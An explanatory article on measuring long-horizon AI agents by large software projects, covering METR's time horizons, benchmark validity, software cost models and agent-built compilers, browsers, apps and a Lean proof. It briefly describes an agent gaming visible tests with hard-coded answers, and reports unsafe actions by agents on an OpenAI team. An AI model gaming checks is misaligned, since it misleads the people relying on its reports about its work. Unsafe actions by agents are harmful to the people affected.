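# Large software projects as a yardstick for long-horizon autonomous agents

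## What does it mean to measure an AI agent by a large software project?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read the state of a computer, take an action such as editing a file or running a program, read the result, and act again. Agents now write whole programs with little human help, and researchers have started to use the size of the project an agent can finish as a measure of its autonomy, meaning how much work it can do without human intervention. Software suits this purpose fairly well because a computer can check much of the result and engineers have decades of experience with what makes big projects go wrong. Programming is also a large part of building better AI systems, so people who worry about fast AI progress closely watch how well agents do it.

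For example, the owner of a bicycle-hire shop might want a program that calculates customers' bills. The owner writes a specification, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough to build from. Under this specification, the first hour is free, each further hour costs two euros, and no day costs more than twelve. The agent works in a repository, the folder that holds the project's files and a record of every change to them. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools, runs its commands and returns the output. Some scaffolds also give the model a memory or other agents to work with.

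The repository contains a test suite, a set of small automatic checks. For example, the tests might check that a three-hour hire costs four euros and a ten-hour hire costs twelve. The agent can run these checks as often as it likes and repair whatever fails. It could also cheat by writing a program that gives the right answer for those two hires and nonsense for every other. So the owner grades the finished program with hidden tests, made from fifty old bills that the agent cannot see while building it.

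Now suppose the shop's old billing program still runs on a computer in the back room, and the agent may type in any hire and see what the old program charges. The old program is then an oracle, which is anything that tells the agent whether an output is right. An oracle makes the job a good deal easier, because the agent never has to wonder what the owner meant. (MirrorCode, a benchmark that asks agents to rebuild existing programs, supplies the original program in this role.)

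### Three meanings of "large"

People call a software project large because it has many lines of code, takes skilled people a long time, or has many parts that depend on each other. These properties often occur together in real projects, so they are easy to mistake for a single property.

A software project can grow large without its parts depending on each other. If a bicycle shop becomes a chain of five hundred branches, each with its own price list in its own file, the repository grows to tens of thousands of lines and somebody spends weeks typing. But no price list affects any other, and whoever enters the prices for Lyon doesn't need to know about the branch in Ghent.

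David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, described a task at the other extreme in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The goal is to find two inputs that produce the same fingerprint under an altered version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Rein gave it as an example of METR's hard tasks, the longest of which take people about six to ten hours. The answer is tiny, and Rein added that the task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions. A task can therefore take hours without having many interlocking steps.

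The parts of a program can depend on one another even when the program is small. If the single shop lets customers reserve a bicycle online, change the reservation, and return the bicycle somewhere else, these features might add only a few hundred lines. But billing then depends on reservations, reservations depend on which bicycles are in stock, and stock depends on where people left them, so a careless change to any of these rules can produce a wrong bill.

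Lines of code are the weakest of the three measures for an agent because a language model can easily produce a lot of text. Human working time is the one researchers have quantified.

### The 50% time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the best-known metric from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take to complete it, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success, as estimated from a curve fitted to its results.

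The first step is to time people on a set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 in January 2026. The easiest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take seconds. People took 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples, and eight hours to speed up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while timed, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers need 20, 60 and 180 minutes, the task counts as a 60-minute task; the ordinary average, 87 minutes, would give the slowest person too much weight. METR excludes failed attempts because, as Rein told AXRP,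 people also fail from boredom or from never having used a particular tool. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable human time, so METR used a value supplied by an expert.

The agent then attempts every task several times, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Last comes the curve. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% to near zero, to the agent's successes against the logarithm of human time. The logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight. Written out, the predicted chance of success p on a task that takes people a time t is

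p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h and β are the two numbers that the fitting procedure chooses to match the agent's record. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is one and p is one half, whatever β may be. So h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer.

Take an imagined agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 1.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
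|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6% |

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of fifteen minutes. Kwa and colleagues measured similar horizons, 59 minutes and about 15 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. An agent with a "one-hour horizon" can thus still fail one time in five at fifteen-minute jobs.

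An agent's 50% success rate on one-hour tasks falls somewhere between passing half of them every time and having an even chance on each, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

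A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in hours of human labour, not how long an agent can run alone. Confusing the two is common enough that METR (2026) listed it first among the metric's limitations. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. An agent that runs for a week without making progress has shown nothing about its horizon.

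### A thousand short problems do not make a long one

METR defines a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. By this rule, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row is a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

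The yardstick depends on this rule. Without it, anybody could make a long task by joining short ones, and the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of scoring. For example, an agent that solves 99% of one-hour problems seems to do a thousand hours of work almost perfectly when a thousand such problems are scored separately. The same agent would pass only about once in 23,000 tries if they were scored as a single pass-or-fail task. Neither result shows whether the agent can keep one complicated piece of work coherent.

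Software projects vary in how decomposable they are. The five hundred price lists are a decomposable task, because workers who know little about the whole can do each part separately. The reservation system is much less decomposable. Knowing that an agent has finished a project of a hundred thousand lines, or one that would have taken a team a year, reveals little about its abilities without also knowing how much the parts depended on each other.

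### What a good milestone needs

A milestone is a stated achievement, such as "an agent builds a working web browser from a specification", whose completion people use to judge how capable agents are or to forecast what comes next. Any such milestone stands in for an ability that nobody can observe directly, a problem psychologists have worried about for seventy years. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows the social-science term "construct" for an ability such as mathematical reasoning, which nobody can measure directly as they would a person's height. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the construct.

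AI benchmarks have a mediocre record on validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Four tests of a software milestone follow fairly directly from the review's eight recommendations: it cannot be split into easy pieces, it can be scored reliably, it cannot be passed from memory, and success at it carries over to real work. If the milestone is meant as a warning, agents must also reach it before the danger arrives.

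Whether a project splits into easy pieces matters because a benchmark should measure only the phenomenon it targets, as Bean and colleagues advise. A project that splits this way measures skill at small tasks, combined with the size of the computing budget. The split can be hard to spot when the finished program is intricate. If the specification comes with five thousand ready-made checks, the agent can use them to find the next small thing to fix.

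Even hidden tests don't make scoring fully reliable. Checking against the bicycle shop's fifty old bills would catch a wrong charge, but a program so tangled that nobody could change its prices would still pass. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. A single celebrated success also doesn't establish a success rate, because the agent may have failed nine times before. If the milestone is stated in human working time, that figure needs checking too. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and this estimate covers only tasks short enough for people to complete while being timed.

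A model may pass a test from memory if its training data included the solution or the original program, a problem called contamination. Bean and colleagues point to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, where models scored markedly lower on fresh questions of the same kind. The bicycle shop would be a very poor milestone for this reason, since the internet is full of billing programs, and a famous large program may be worse. One check is to remove every task that the public can read and see how the results change. When METR tried this, most models' horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from almost twelve hours to just over seven. Anthropic said that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is due to a handful of tasks on which the model happened to be strong. A large drop is therefore a reason to suspect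 contamination, but it isn't proof.

Whether success carries over to real work depends on what the test leaves out. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or real-time coordination with others. The average task had about three of these features and none had more than eight, while they estimated that writing a good research paper has between nine and fifteen. Each extra feature lowered success by roughly 8% beyond what the task's length predicted. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as its maintainers did. An "eight-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer eight hours, but may take someone who knows the system an hour or less. Making tasks more realistic also makes them harder to score reliably, because a scoring program often cannot check the features that make a project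 realistic.

A milestone used as an alarm has to come early, a requirement that the literature on benchmark validity does not impose. Rein told AXRP that METR's chief concern is AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, because progress could then outrun the methods for checking that a system is safe. Asked in September 2025 what horizon should cause alarm, Rein offered 40 hours, one working week, as a rough heuristic, and said that METR did not really know. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to such automation were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. If Rein's guess is roughly right, a milestone that takes a skilled team a year of tightly connected work would come too late to serve as a warning.

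## Why is one large project harder than many small ones?

Planners of software projects have long believed that a program ten times as long takes more than ten times the work. Economists would call this a diseconomy of scale, meaning that each line costs more as the program grows. The best-known formula for it belongs to COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 to help managers predict how much labour a program would need:

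effort = a × (thousands of lines)^b

Effort is measured in person-months (one person's work for a month), and a and b are numbers chosen to match past projects. Doubling the size of the program doubles the work if b is 1, and more than doubles it if b is above 1.

In *Ada COCOMO and the Ada Process Model*, Boehm and Royce set a at 2.8 and b at 1.20 for demanding real-time software. A program of 100,000 lines then takes 2.8 × 100^1.20, or about 703 person-months. One of 10,000 lines takes 2.8 × 10^1.20, or about 44, so ten of them take 444. The large program takes about 1.6 times as much work as the ten small ones for the same number of lines. In general, one program takes n^(b−1) times as much work as n equal programs of the same total length, so the ratio doesn't depend on a. The ten small programs wouldn't do the same job, because nobody has made them work together.

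Boehm and Royce attribute the extra cost to many people working at once on closely dependent pieces that are not fully defined and keep changing, rather than to length itself. If an issue involves five people, there are 10 pairs who may need to talk, and with fifty people there are 1,225. Late discoveries also add to the cost if they force the team to redesign the interfaces through which the parts exchange information.

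They thought a project could avoid most of this. They put b at 1.04 for a project where a small team settles the interfaces and the biggest risks before everybody else starts, and the requirements then stay stable. The same 100,000 lines would then take 336 person-months, less than half as many as before, and the large program would take only 1.1 times as much effort as ten small ones. When they wrote, their company, TRW, had used the method on one small internal project and was two years into a three-year project for the US Air Force, so the lower exponent was probably more a forecast than a measurement. *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* describes Boehm's later model, which also lets the exponent vary with the features of the project. If this is right, much of the extra effort that large projects need depends on how people organise the work.

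### Is the exponent really above one?

Boehm calibrated the original model to 56 projects and checked it on seven later ones. The model's estimates fell within 20% of the actual effort about 70% of the time. That accuracy is respectable, but it is weak evidence about b alone, because the full model also adjusts each estimate for more than a dozen other ratings, such as the reliability the customer requires.

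Researchers normally estimate b by plotting the logarithm of effort against the logarithm of size for a set of finished projects and fitting a straight line, whose slope is b. Their estimates vary widely. Jørgensen and Kitchenham, in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, cite a survey of twelve studies with exponents from 0.66 to 1.49. Eight were below 1, which would mean that large programs take less effort per line than small ones. Walston and Felix got 0.91 from IBM's projects, according to *COCOMO*, a University of Pittsburgh teaching page. Briand, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *Explaining the Cost of European Space and Military Projects*, got 0.73 from 64 projects, many of them presumably the demanding kind for which Boehm's exponent is highest.

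| Exponent b | Where it comes from | Cost of one 100,000-line program relative to ten of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | Lowest of the twelve studies | 0.5 times |
| 0.73 | Briand and colleagues | 0.5 times |
| 0.91 | Walston and Felix | 0.8 times |
| 1.04 | Boehm and Royce, well-prepared project | 1.1 times |
| 1.20 | Boehm and Royce, typical project | 1.6 times |
| 1.49 | Highest of the twelve studies | 3.1 times |

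Jørgensen and Kitchenham argue persuasively that nobody should read b as evidence about economies of scale. Random errors in the variable on the horizontal axis make a fitted line too flat, and both size and effort contain such errors because people count lines inconsistently and log hours carelessly. A researcher who predicts effort from size will therefore get too low a value for b and see economies of scale, while one who predicts size from effort and then solves the equation for effort will get too high a value and see diseconomies of scale.

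To demonstrate this, they simulated 3,000 projects whose true effort was exactly proportional to their size, then added random errors of about 10% to both figures. The usual method gave b = 0.80 and the reversed method gave 1.25, when the true value was 1. Real databases often leave out small projects, and dropping the quarter of projects with the least effort lowered b to 0.55. Ten real data sets showed the same pattern: the usual method never produced a significant diseconomy of scale, and the reversed method never produced a significant economy.

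COCOMO's exponent b of 1.20 could still be too high because of a missing variable. Errors in measuring size can't explain the high value, since they pull b down. When Jørgensen and Kitchenham accounted for each project's length in months, b in one data set fell from 0.94 to 0.71. If Boehm's larger projects were also harder in kind, that would raise b.

It's also possible that costs per line fall at first and rise later. A larger project spreads fixed costs such as tools over more lines, until growing overheads outweigh the savings. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, proposed a model that allows for both effects. Briand and colleagues report that Banker and Kemerer found evidence of both across nine data sets, and that the most productive size varied widely. Comstock, Jiang and Davies (2011), in *Economies and diseconomies of scale in software development*,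 still reported no consensus.

Briand and colleagues found that program size alone explained about 40% of the variation in effort, and that adding peak team size raised this to about 72%. For programs of equal length, doubling the team went with almost double the effort. Some of this is arithmetic, because effort is people multiplied by time, and managers may also give harder jobs to bigger teams. Still, in these data effort per line fell with program length and rose with team size. This matters for agents because one agent may be able to write a program that would have needed fifty people.

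### Seventeen large projects from the inside

Cost data can't show how people on a large project spend the extra time. Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, interviewed staff from 17 large projects and found three recurring problems. The systems were mostly military and usually took hundreds of people five years or more, according to C2 Wiki's *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, a programmers' summary of the paper.

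Few people understood the application domain, the field the software was for. A good programmer may know nothing about how a warship tracks aircraft or how a hire shop handles a damaged bicycle. Many projects relied on one or two people, usually senior engineers, to take the main responsibility. Designers also needed descriptions of how people would use the system, but customers seldom shared them.

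Requirements changed and conflicted with one another. A project that lasts five years gives its customers five years to change their minds, and a system with many customers has to satisfy people who want incompatible things. Then there were breakdowns in communication. One team might change what a part does without telling another team that relies on it. (Conway's law, the observation that a system's structure tends to copy the communication structure of the organisation that built it, is about a related problem.)

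*A field study of the software design process for large systems* is good evidence that these problems are common on large projects. It is weaker evidence that size causes them, because Curtis and colleagues had no small projects for comparison and relied on what participants told them. Size is still a plausible cause, since nobody knows every rule that a national air-defence system has to follow, whereas the owner of a bicycle shop can know all the rules for its billing program.

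### Brooks's essential and accidental complexity

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained why better tools wouldn't make such problems go away. He separated essential complexity, which comes from what the program must do, from accidental complexity, which comes from the means of expressing it. The bicycle shop's rule that no day costs more than twelve euros is essential complexity, and so is deciding whether a hire from eight in the evening to eight in the morning falls under one daily limit or two. Writing the rule in a particular programming language is accidental complexity.

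Brooks gave four reasons why software is inherently hard to build. It is complex, with few repeated parts. It has to conform to other systems and institutions, whose rules may be arbitrary. People keep asking to change it, and each change can damage the original structure. It is also invisible, with no natural picture like the floor plan of a building.

Complexity has the most to do with size. According to *No Silver Bullet*, a larger program has more different parts, and because most of them interact, the complexity of the whole grows much faster than its length. The bicycle chain's five hundred price lists avoid this because they repeat one simple part. Engineers try to make large programs more like the price lists through architecture, the division of a system into parts and the rules for how those parts may depend on one another. Brooks based his argument on experience and did not measure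 how fast complexity grows.

If accidental work takes a share f of all effort, a tool that removes all of it makes programmers 1/(1−f) times as productive. Removing accidental work that takes half the effort only doubles productivity. *No Silver Bullet* points out that a tenfold gain requires f to be nine tenths, and Brooks doubted that so much of the work was still accidental.

Brooks's arithmetic doesn't rule out agents speeding up software projects tenfold. It applies to tools that remove only accidental work, and an agent can also design and test a program, which Brooks counted as essential work. Work is essential if somebody or something has to do it, whether or not a machine can.

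### How badly do large projects overrun?

Overrun statistics are the usual evidence that large projects go wrong, but the most famous one is probably incorrect. The Standish Group, a consultancy, claimed in its 1994 CHAOS report that software projects exceeded their budgets by 189% on average. In 2006, Jørgensen and Moløkken argued in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* that there was good reason to doubt this figure. Their earlier review, Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, had found average overruns of 30 to 40% in other surveys, with 60 to 80% of projects exceeding their planned effort or schedule. That review gave the CHAOS figure as 89%, which would be the overrun if 189% were the final cost as a percentage of the estimate.

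*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects, and the results didn't reflect what had happened in those projects. Standish judged success only by how well a project met its forecasts of cost, time and features, and counted errors in only one direction. A company that doubled all its estimates would therefore look much more successful.

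The typical project does fairly well. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) covers 1,355 public-sector projects that cost $130 million and lasted 35 months on average. The typical one stayed within budget and took 24% longer than planned. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses a larger sample from firms and US government agencies. Among the 4,677 projects with cost data, the median project cost what its planners expected, but the average project cost 1.8 times as much because a few ran far over budget. In total, 1,870 projects went over budget, and 495, about 11% of the sample, more than doubled in cost (*Author's clarification*, 2023).

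Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the worst overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. By their fit, about two in five of the projects that reach double their budget go on to reach four times it, and about two in five of those reach eight times. A manager who plans for the typical overrun will be badly unprepared for these cases.

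None of this shows that large projects overrun more in proportion to their budgets. Flyvbjerg and colleagues divided their sample into three groups by estimated cost and found no significant difference between the groups' tails. The worst ratio in the sample came from a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. The sample is limited, since only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to take part and it contains no cancelled projects. More fundamentally, an overrun measures the error in a forecast, so a very difficult project has no overrun if its planners expected the difficulty.

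Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen because trouble in one component spreads to others that depend on it. They simulated projects with 300 components, of which about half had no dependencies and one had links to 75 others. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component went over budget and passed an equal overrun to everything downstream. The resulting costs roughly followed a power law. But the simulation assumes that links are uneven and that overruns spread at full strength, so it shows only that interdependence could produce such a pattern.

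### Which difficulties would agents share?

Some well-known claims about large projects are folklore or close to it, including the 189% overrun, the rule that b always exceeds 1, and the "cone of uncertainty". The cone is a chart in which early estimates may be wrong by a factor of four in either direction and improve as the project goes on. *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a chapter from a Leanpub book about software folklore, traces the chart to Boehm's 1981 book, where Boehm acknowledges in a footnote that he set the ranges subjectively.

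Changing requirements and the effort of communication have better support, because both appear in Boehm and Royce's account and in the interviews by Curtis and colleagues. The team-size data of Briand and colleagues also fit the idea that communication takes a lot of effort. The evidence for thin domain knowledge comes mainly from the interviews. The argument for interdependence is strong, but few studies have measured it directly. Nobody has randomly assigned programs of different sizes to comparable teams, an experiment that would be prohibitively expensive for large programs.

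Each of these difficulties comes partly from the problem and partly from the limits of the people working on it.

| Difficulty | What comes from the problem | What comes from human limits |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependent parts | A change in one part can break another | Nobody remembers all the connections |
| Changing requirements | Customers disagree, and their needs change | News of a change reaches some workers late |
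| Thin domain knowledge | Some rules exist only in customers' heads | Experts take years to train, and then they leave |
| Communication | Decisions about connected parts must agree | Meetings are slow, and new staff need teaching |

Agents might escape the human limits, though perhaps only partly. An agent can read a long specification in minutes and doesn't resign halfway through the project. Copies of it can share notes instantly, which could weaken Brooks's law, the principle that adding people to a late project makes it later. But a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that starts afresh without good notes is much like a new employee.

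An agent's speed and memory don't remove the difficulties that come from the problem itself. However fast an agent is, it can't work out the bicycle shop's policy on overnight hires if the owner has never decided on one. A benchmark with a complete, fixed specification and an oracle does remove most of the difficulty with requirements and domain knowledge, which leaves interdependence between the parts as the main difficulty that comes from the problem.

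## What have agents built with little human help?

Most large programs that agents have built so far imitate something people had already finished. The right result was clear from the start for a C compiler, a web browser, a set of Adobe clones and a computer-checked version of a famous proof, and some of these projects had a working original to compare against. They therefore mainly test whether agents can make many parts work together. Two products at OpenAI are different because they had to satisfy real users.

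| Build | Agents | Time | Size | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16, running Claude Opus 4.6 | Two weeks | 100,000 lines | One researcher wrote the tests and changed them when the agents got stuck |
| Cursor's web browser | Hundreds, running GPT-5.2 | About a week | Over a million lines | Set the goal and designed the scaffold |
| ArtCraft's first seven applications | Mostly Claude Opus 5.5, number unknown | Six weeks | About 500,000 lines each | A small team started them, then hundreds of outsiders joined |
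| Internal product at OpenAI | Codex, number unknown | Five months | About a million lines | Three engineers, later seven, set tasks and rules |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens, running an internal Anthropic model | 11 days | 13 million lines | Stated the goal and suggested priorities |

### A compiler that can build Linux

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 agents wrote a compiler for the language C. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents had no internet access and used just under $20,000 of computing. Their compiler can build a working kernel for three families of processor, though it needs some help from an existing compiler on one of them. It passes 99% of the checks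 in most compiler test suites, and it also compiles several well-known databases and the computer game Doom.

The scaffold was a short script that gave an agent its instructions and started a new session whenever the last one ended. The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, so the average session can't have lasted much more than three hours. Each session began with no memory of the others and relied on notes that earlier sessions had left in the repository, so no single agent had to keep track of the project for the full two weeks.

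No agent was in charge of the others. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file called a lock in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the system that tracks changes forced the second to pick another. An agent that finished a task merged its work with the other agents' work and removed the lock. Agents often changed the same piece of code, which caused merge conflicts, but Carlini reports that they could resolve them.

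Running 16 agents in parallel worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Later, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile. The Linux kernel was harder to divide. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents did no better than one.

Carlini got the agents working on different bugs again by using GCC, a long-established free compiler, as a known-good reference. For each agent, the new compiler compiled a different random selection of the kernel's files and GCC compiled the rest. If the kernel worked, the selection was fine. If it didn't, the agent gave some of the suspect files back to GCC and tried again. An agent that halves the suspects each time needs at most seven tries to find one bad file among a hundred. Some files worked separately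 and failed only in combination, so the agents also had to search for bad pairs, and a hundred files contain 4,950 pairs.

In this episode, a person reworked a task that couldn't be split into smaller ones so that it could be, and the agents then did the smaller tasks. That human contribution matters when using large software projects to measure how well agents work autonomously.

The project had two other problems that are common in large software projects. Agents often wrote code for something the program could already do, so Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. Others looked after documentation, speed and overall design. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but later attempts to fix the compiler's remaining faults still often broke features that had worked. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly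 reached the limits of the model's abilities.

The new compiler still has substantial faults. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, the code for one stage of starting Linux must fit in 32 kilobytes. The compiler produces more than 60 kilobytes for that stage, so it calls GCC instead. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. Even with every optimisation turned on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation turned off. Carlini judged the source code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's.

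Outsiders mostly argued about where the achievement came from. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) reported two serious objections. An engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and finding ways around obstacles, and the model had probably trained on the source code of existing compilers, which it could draw on even without internet access. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, also objected to comparing the two weeks with GCC's 37 years of development, because GCC already worked for the C of its day in 1987. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, published by the programmers' association ACCU, asked whether Anthropic had commercialised monkeys at keyboards or created "an effective sheep herder". The second description is fairly accurate, because Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the agents' working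 environment.

### Clones of a browser and of Photoshop

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, announced in January 2026 that its agents had written a web browser from scratch, producing a million lines of code. Programmers who downloaded the code complained that it didn't compile, so they couldn't run it, and that it relied partly on existing open-source components. After Cursor repaired the code, the browser could display web pages, though with visible mistakes. The agents had produced a good part of a browser, but the announcement had made it sound more finished than it was.

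The ArtCraft suite, an attempt to replace commercial programs such as Photoshop and Word with free ones, grew even faster. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 11,760 commits (recorded changes) and 2.6 million lines of code in the suite's first 12 days of public history. At least 61% of the commits named an AI as co-author. The suite also had 30,928 test functions, but that number is less reassuring because agents probably wrote many of them.

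According to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026), the developer promoted the clones by projecting roughly full parity within a month, then told a programmers' forum that they were "not anywhere close to ready". The project's roadmap listed it as 45% ready for real work, with an estimated 2,300 to 4,100 more agent-hours needed for full parity. A hundred agents could do that in one or two days if the work split perfectly among them, but that isn't a safe assumption.

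In *ArtCraft review*, Popular AI (2026) tested the applications in October and reached a similar verdict of "not yet" for most professionals. The photo editor could do real editing, and the drawing program handled ordinary jobs. But performance was uneven, professional features were incomplete, and some functions that looked finished in a simple demonstration proved unfinished when the reviewers tested them further.

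Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) describes a preprint by Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch, who examined the public records of 13 ArtCraft applications up to mid-November. Agents generated almost all of the initial code, and then people from outside the projects took over most of the work. Within six weeks, the first seven applications averaged about 300 contributors each. Popular projects from before AI agents took about three years to attract that many.

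Sobania and Briesch classified 30 to 40% of all commits and pull requests (proposed changes) as bug fixes, up to twice the older projects' initial share. They interpret this as a sign that agent-written foundations need more repair. That's plausible, but sudden fame also brings thousands of users who find bugs, whereas the older projects gained their users over years. The share also depends on the counting rule, which treated every commit in a bug-fixing pull request as a fix.

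*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) provides better evidence for the first reading. It compared 6,774 accepted pull requests from agents with 5,044 from people in the same repositories over the same period. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. For example, if 10% of the human changes needed one, about 15% of the agents' would. About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent that wrote the change, so more repairs don't necessarily require more people.

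In ArtCraft's case, nobody knows who did the repairs. Sobania and Briesch could recognise an agent's work only if it left a trace, such as a co-author line, and by 12 October nearly all of the core team's contributions to the first seven applications no longer had such a trace. The team may have stopped using agents or just stopped labelling their work. Sobania and Briesch also acknowledge that ArtCraft is a special case, because Adobe and Microsoft had already made many of the design decisions.

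### New products with no human-written code

OpenAI's internal product is a better test of how agents handle unclear requirements. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) described how three engineers, later seven, directed OpenAI's programming agent Codex for five months without writing any code themselves. The agents opened and merged about 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people inside the company used the product. Lopopolo estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

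That estimate doesn't fit well with the size of the program. Three to seven engineers working for five months comes to 15 to 35 person-months, so by that estimate the same job by hand would have taken roughly 150 to 350. The COCOMO formula gives about 3,700 person-months for a million lines, even on a well-prepared project. The gap is partly because the formula's numbers are for demanding real-time software and the million lines include documentation and internal tools. Still, a gap of more than tenfold suggests that a million lines written by agents represent much less work than a million written by people. Using the old formulas to convert an agent's line count into human labour will probably give an answer that is far too high.

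The engineers had plenty to do. Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and structure, so when an agent failed, the engineers worked out what was missing and had Codex add it. They divided the program into layers and set up automatic checks to reject code that broke the rules about which layers could depend on which. Lopopolo notes that teams usually put off such strictness until they have hundreds of engineers. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", code that copied poor patterns already in the repository. Then it wrote its standards down as rules and had agents check regularly for violations. People chose the priorities and turned users' complaints into requirements, so the agents never had to work out alone what the product should do.

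A second OpenAI team built the advertising product for ChatGPT in a similar way. According to the programme of QCon San Francisco (2026), a conference for software engineers, Brian Yang's team used Codex from the first day and took the product to more than $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. People kept control of the product's purpose, architecture, constraints and release decisions. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) adds that no human wrote any of the code, and that the problems Yang described included slop and unsafe actions by agents. OpenAI trusted agent-written code with an important business, but the revenue is weak evidence of the software's quality, because ChatGPT's audience is so large that almost any working advertising system would have made a lot of money.

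*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a more ordinary example. A company had an agent build the first version of its software on Replit, an online programming platform, and moved about 241,000 lines of code into its own systems in July 2026. Many of the defects appeared only under real data and heavy use. Since then, five developers have worked on the program with substantial help from agents, releasing a new version on most business days.

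### Thirteen million lines of proof

The largest of these builds is a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude agents had formalised the whole proof in 11 days.

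Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, checked the files separately and confirmed the result in Xena's *FLT* (2026). His project has £1 million over five years, and he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more. The agents produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. At the compiler project's overall price per output token, these would cost about $860,000, but the two projects used different models, so the true cost could be very different.

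Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that agents had lost track of dependencies and duplicated each other's work. Anthropic then adopted the Prove2Me platform, which DAPLab, a Columbia University group, had built. The platform keeps a graph of every theorem statement and the theorems it relies on, so an agent can see what needs proving next. It also describes each statement in ordinary language, so that agents can find and reuse existing results. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones.

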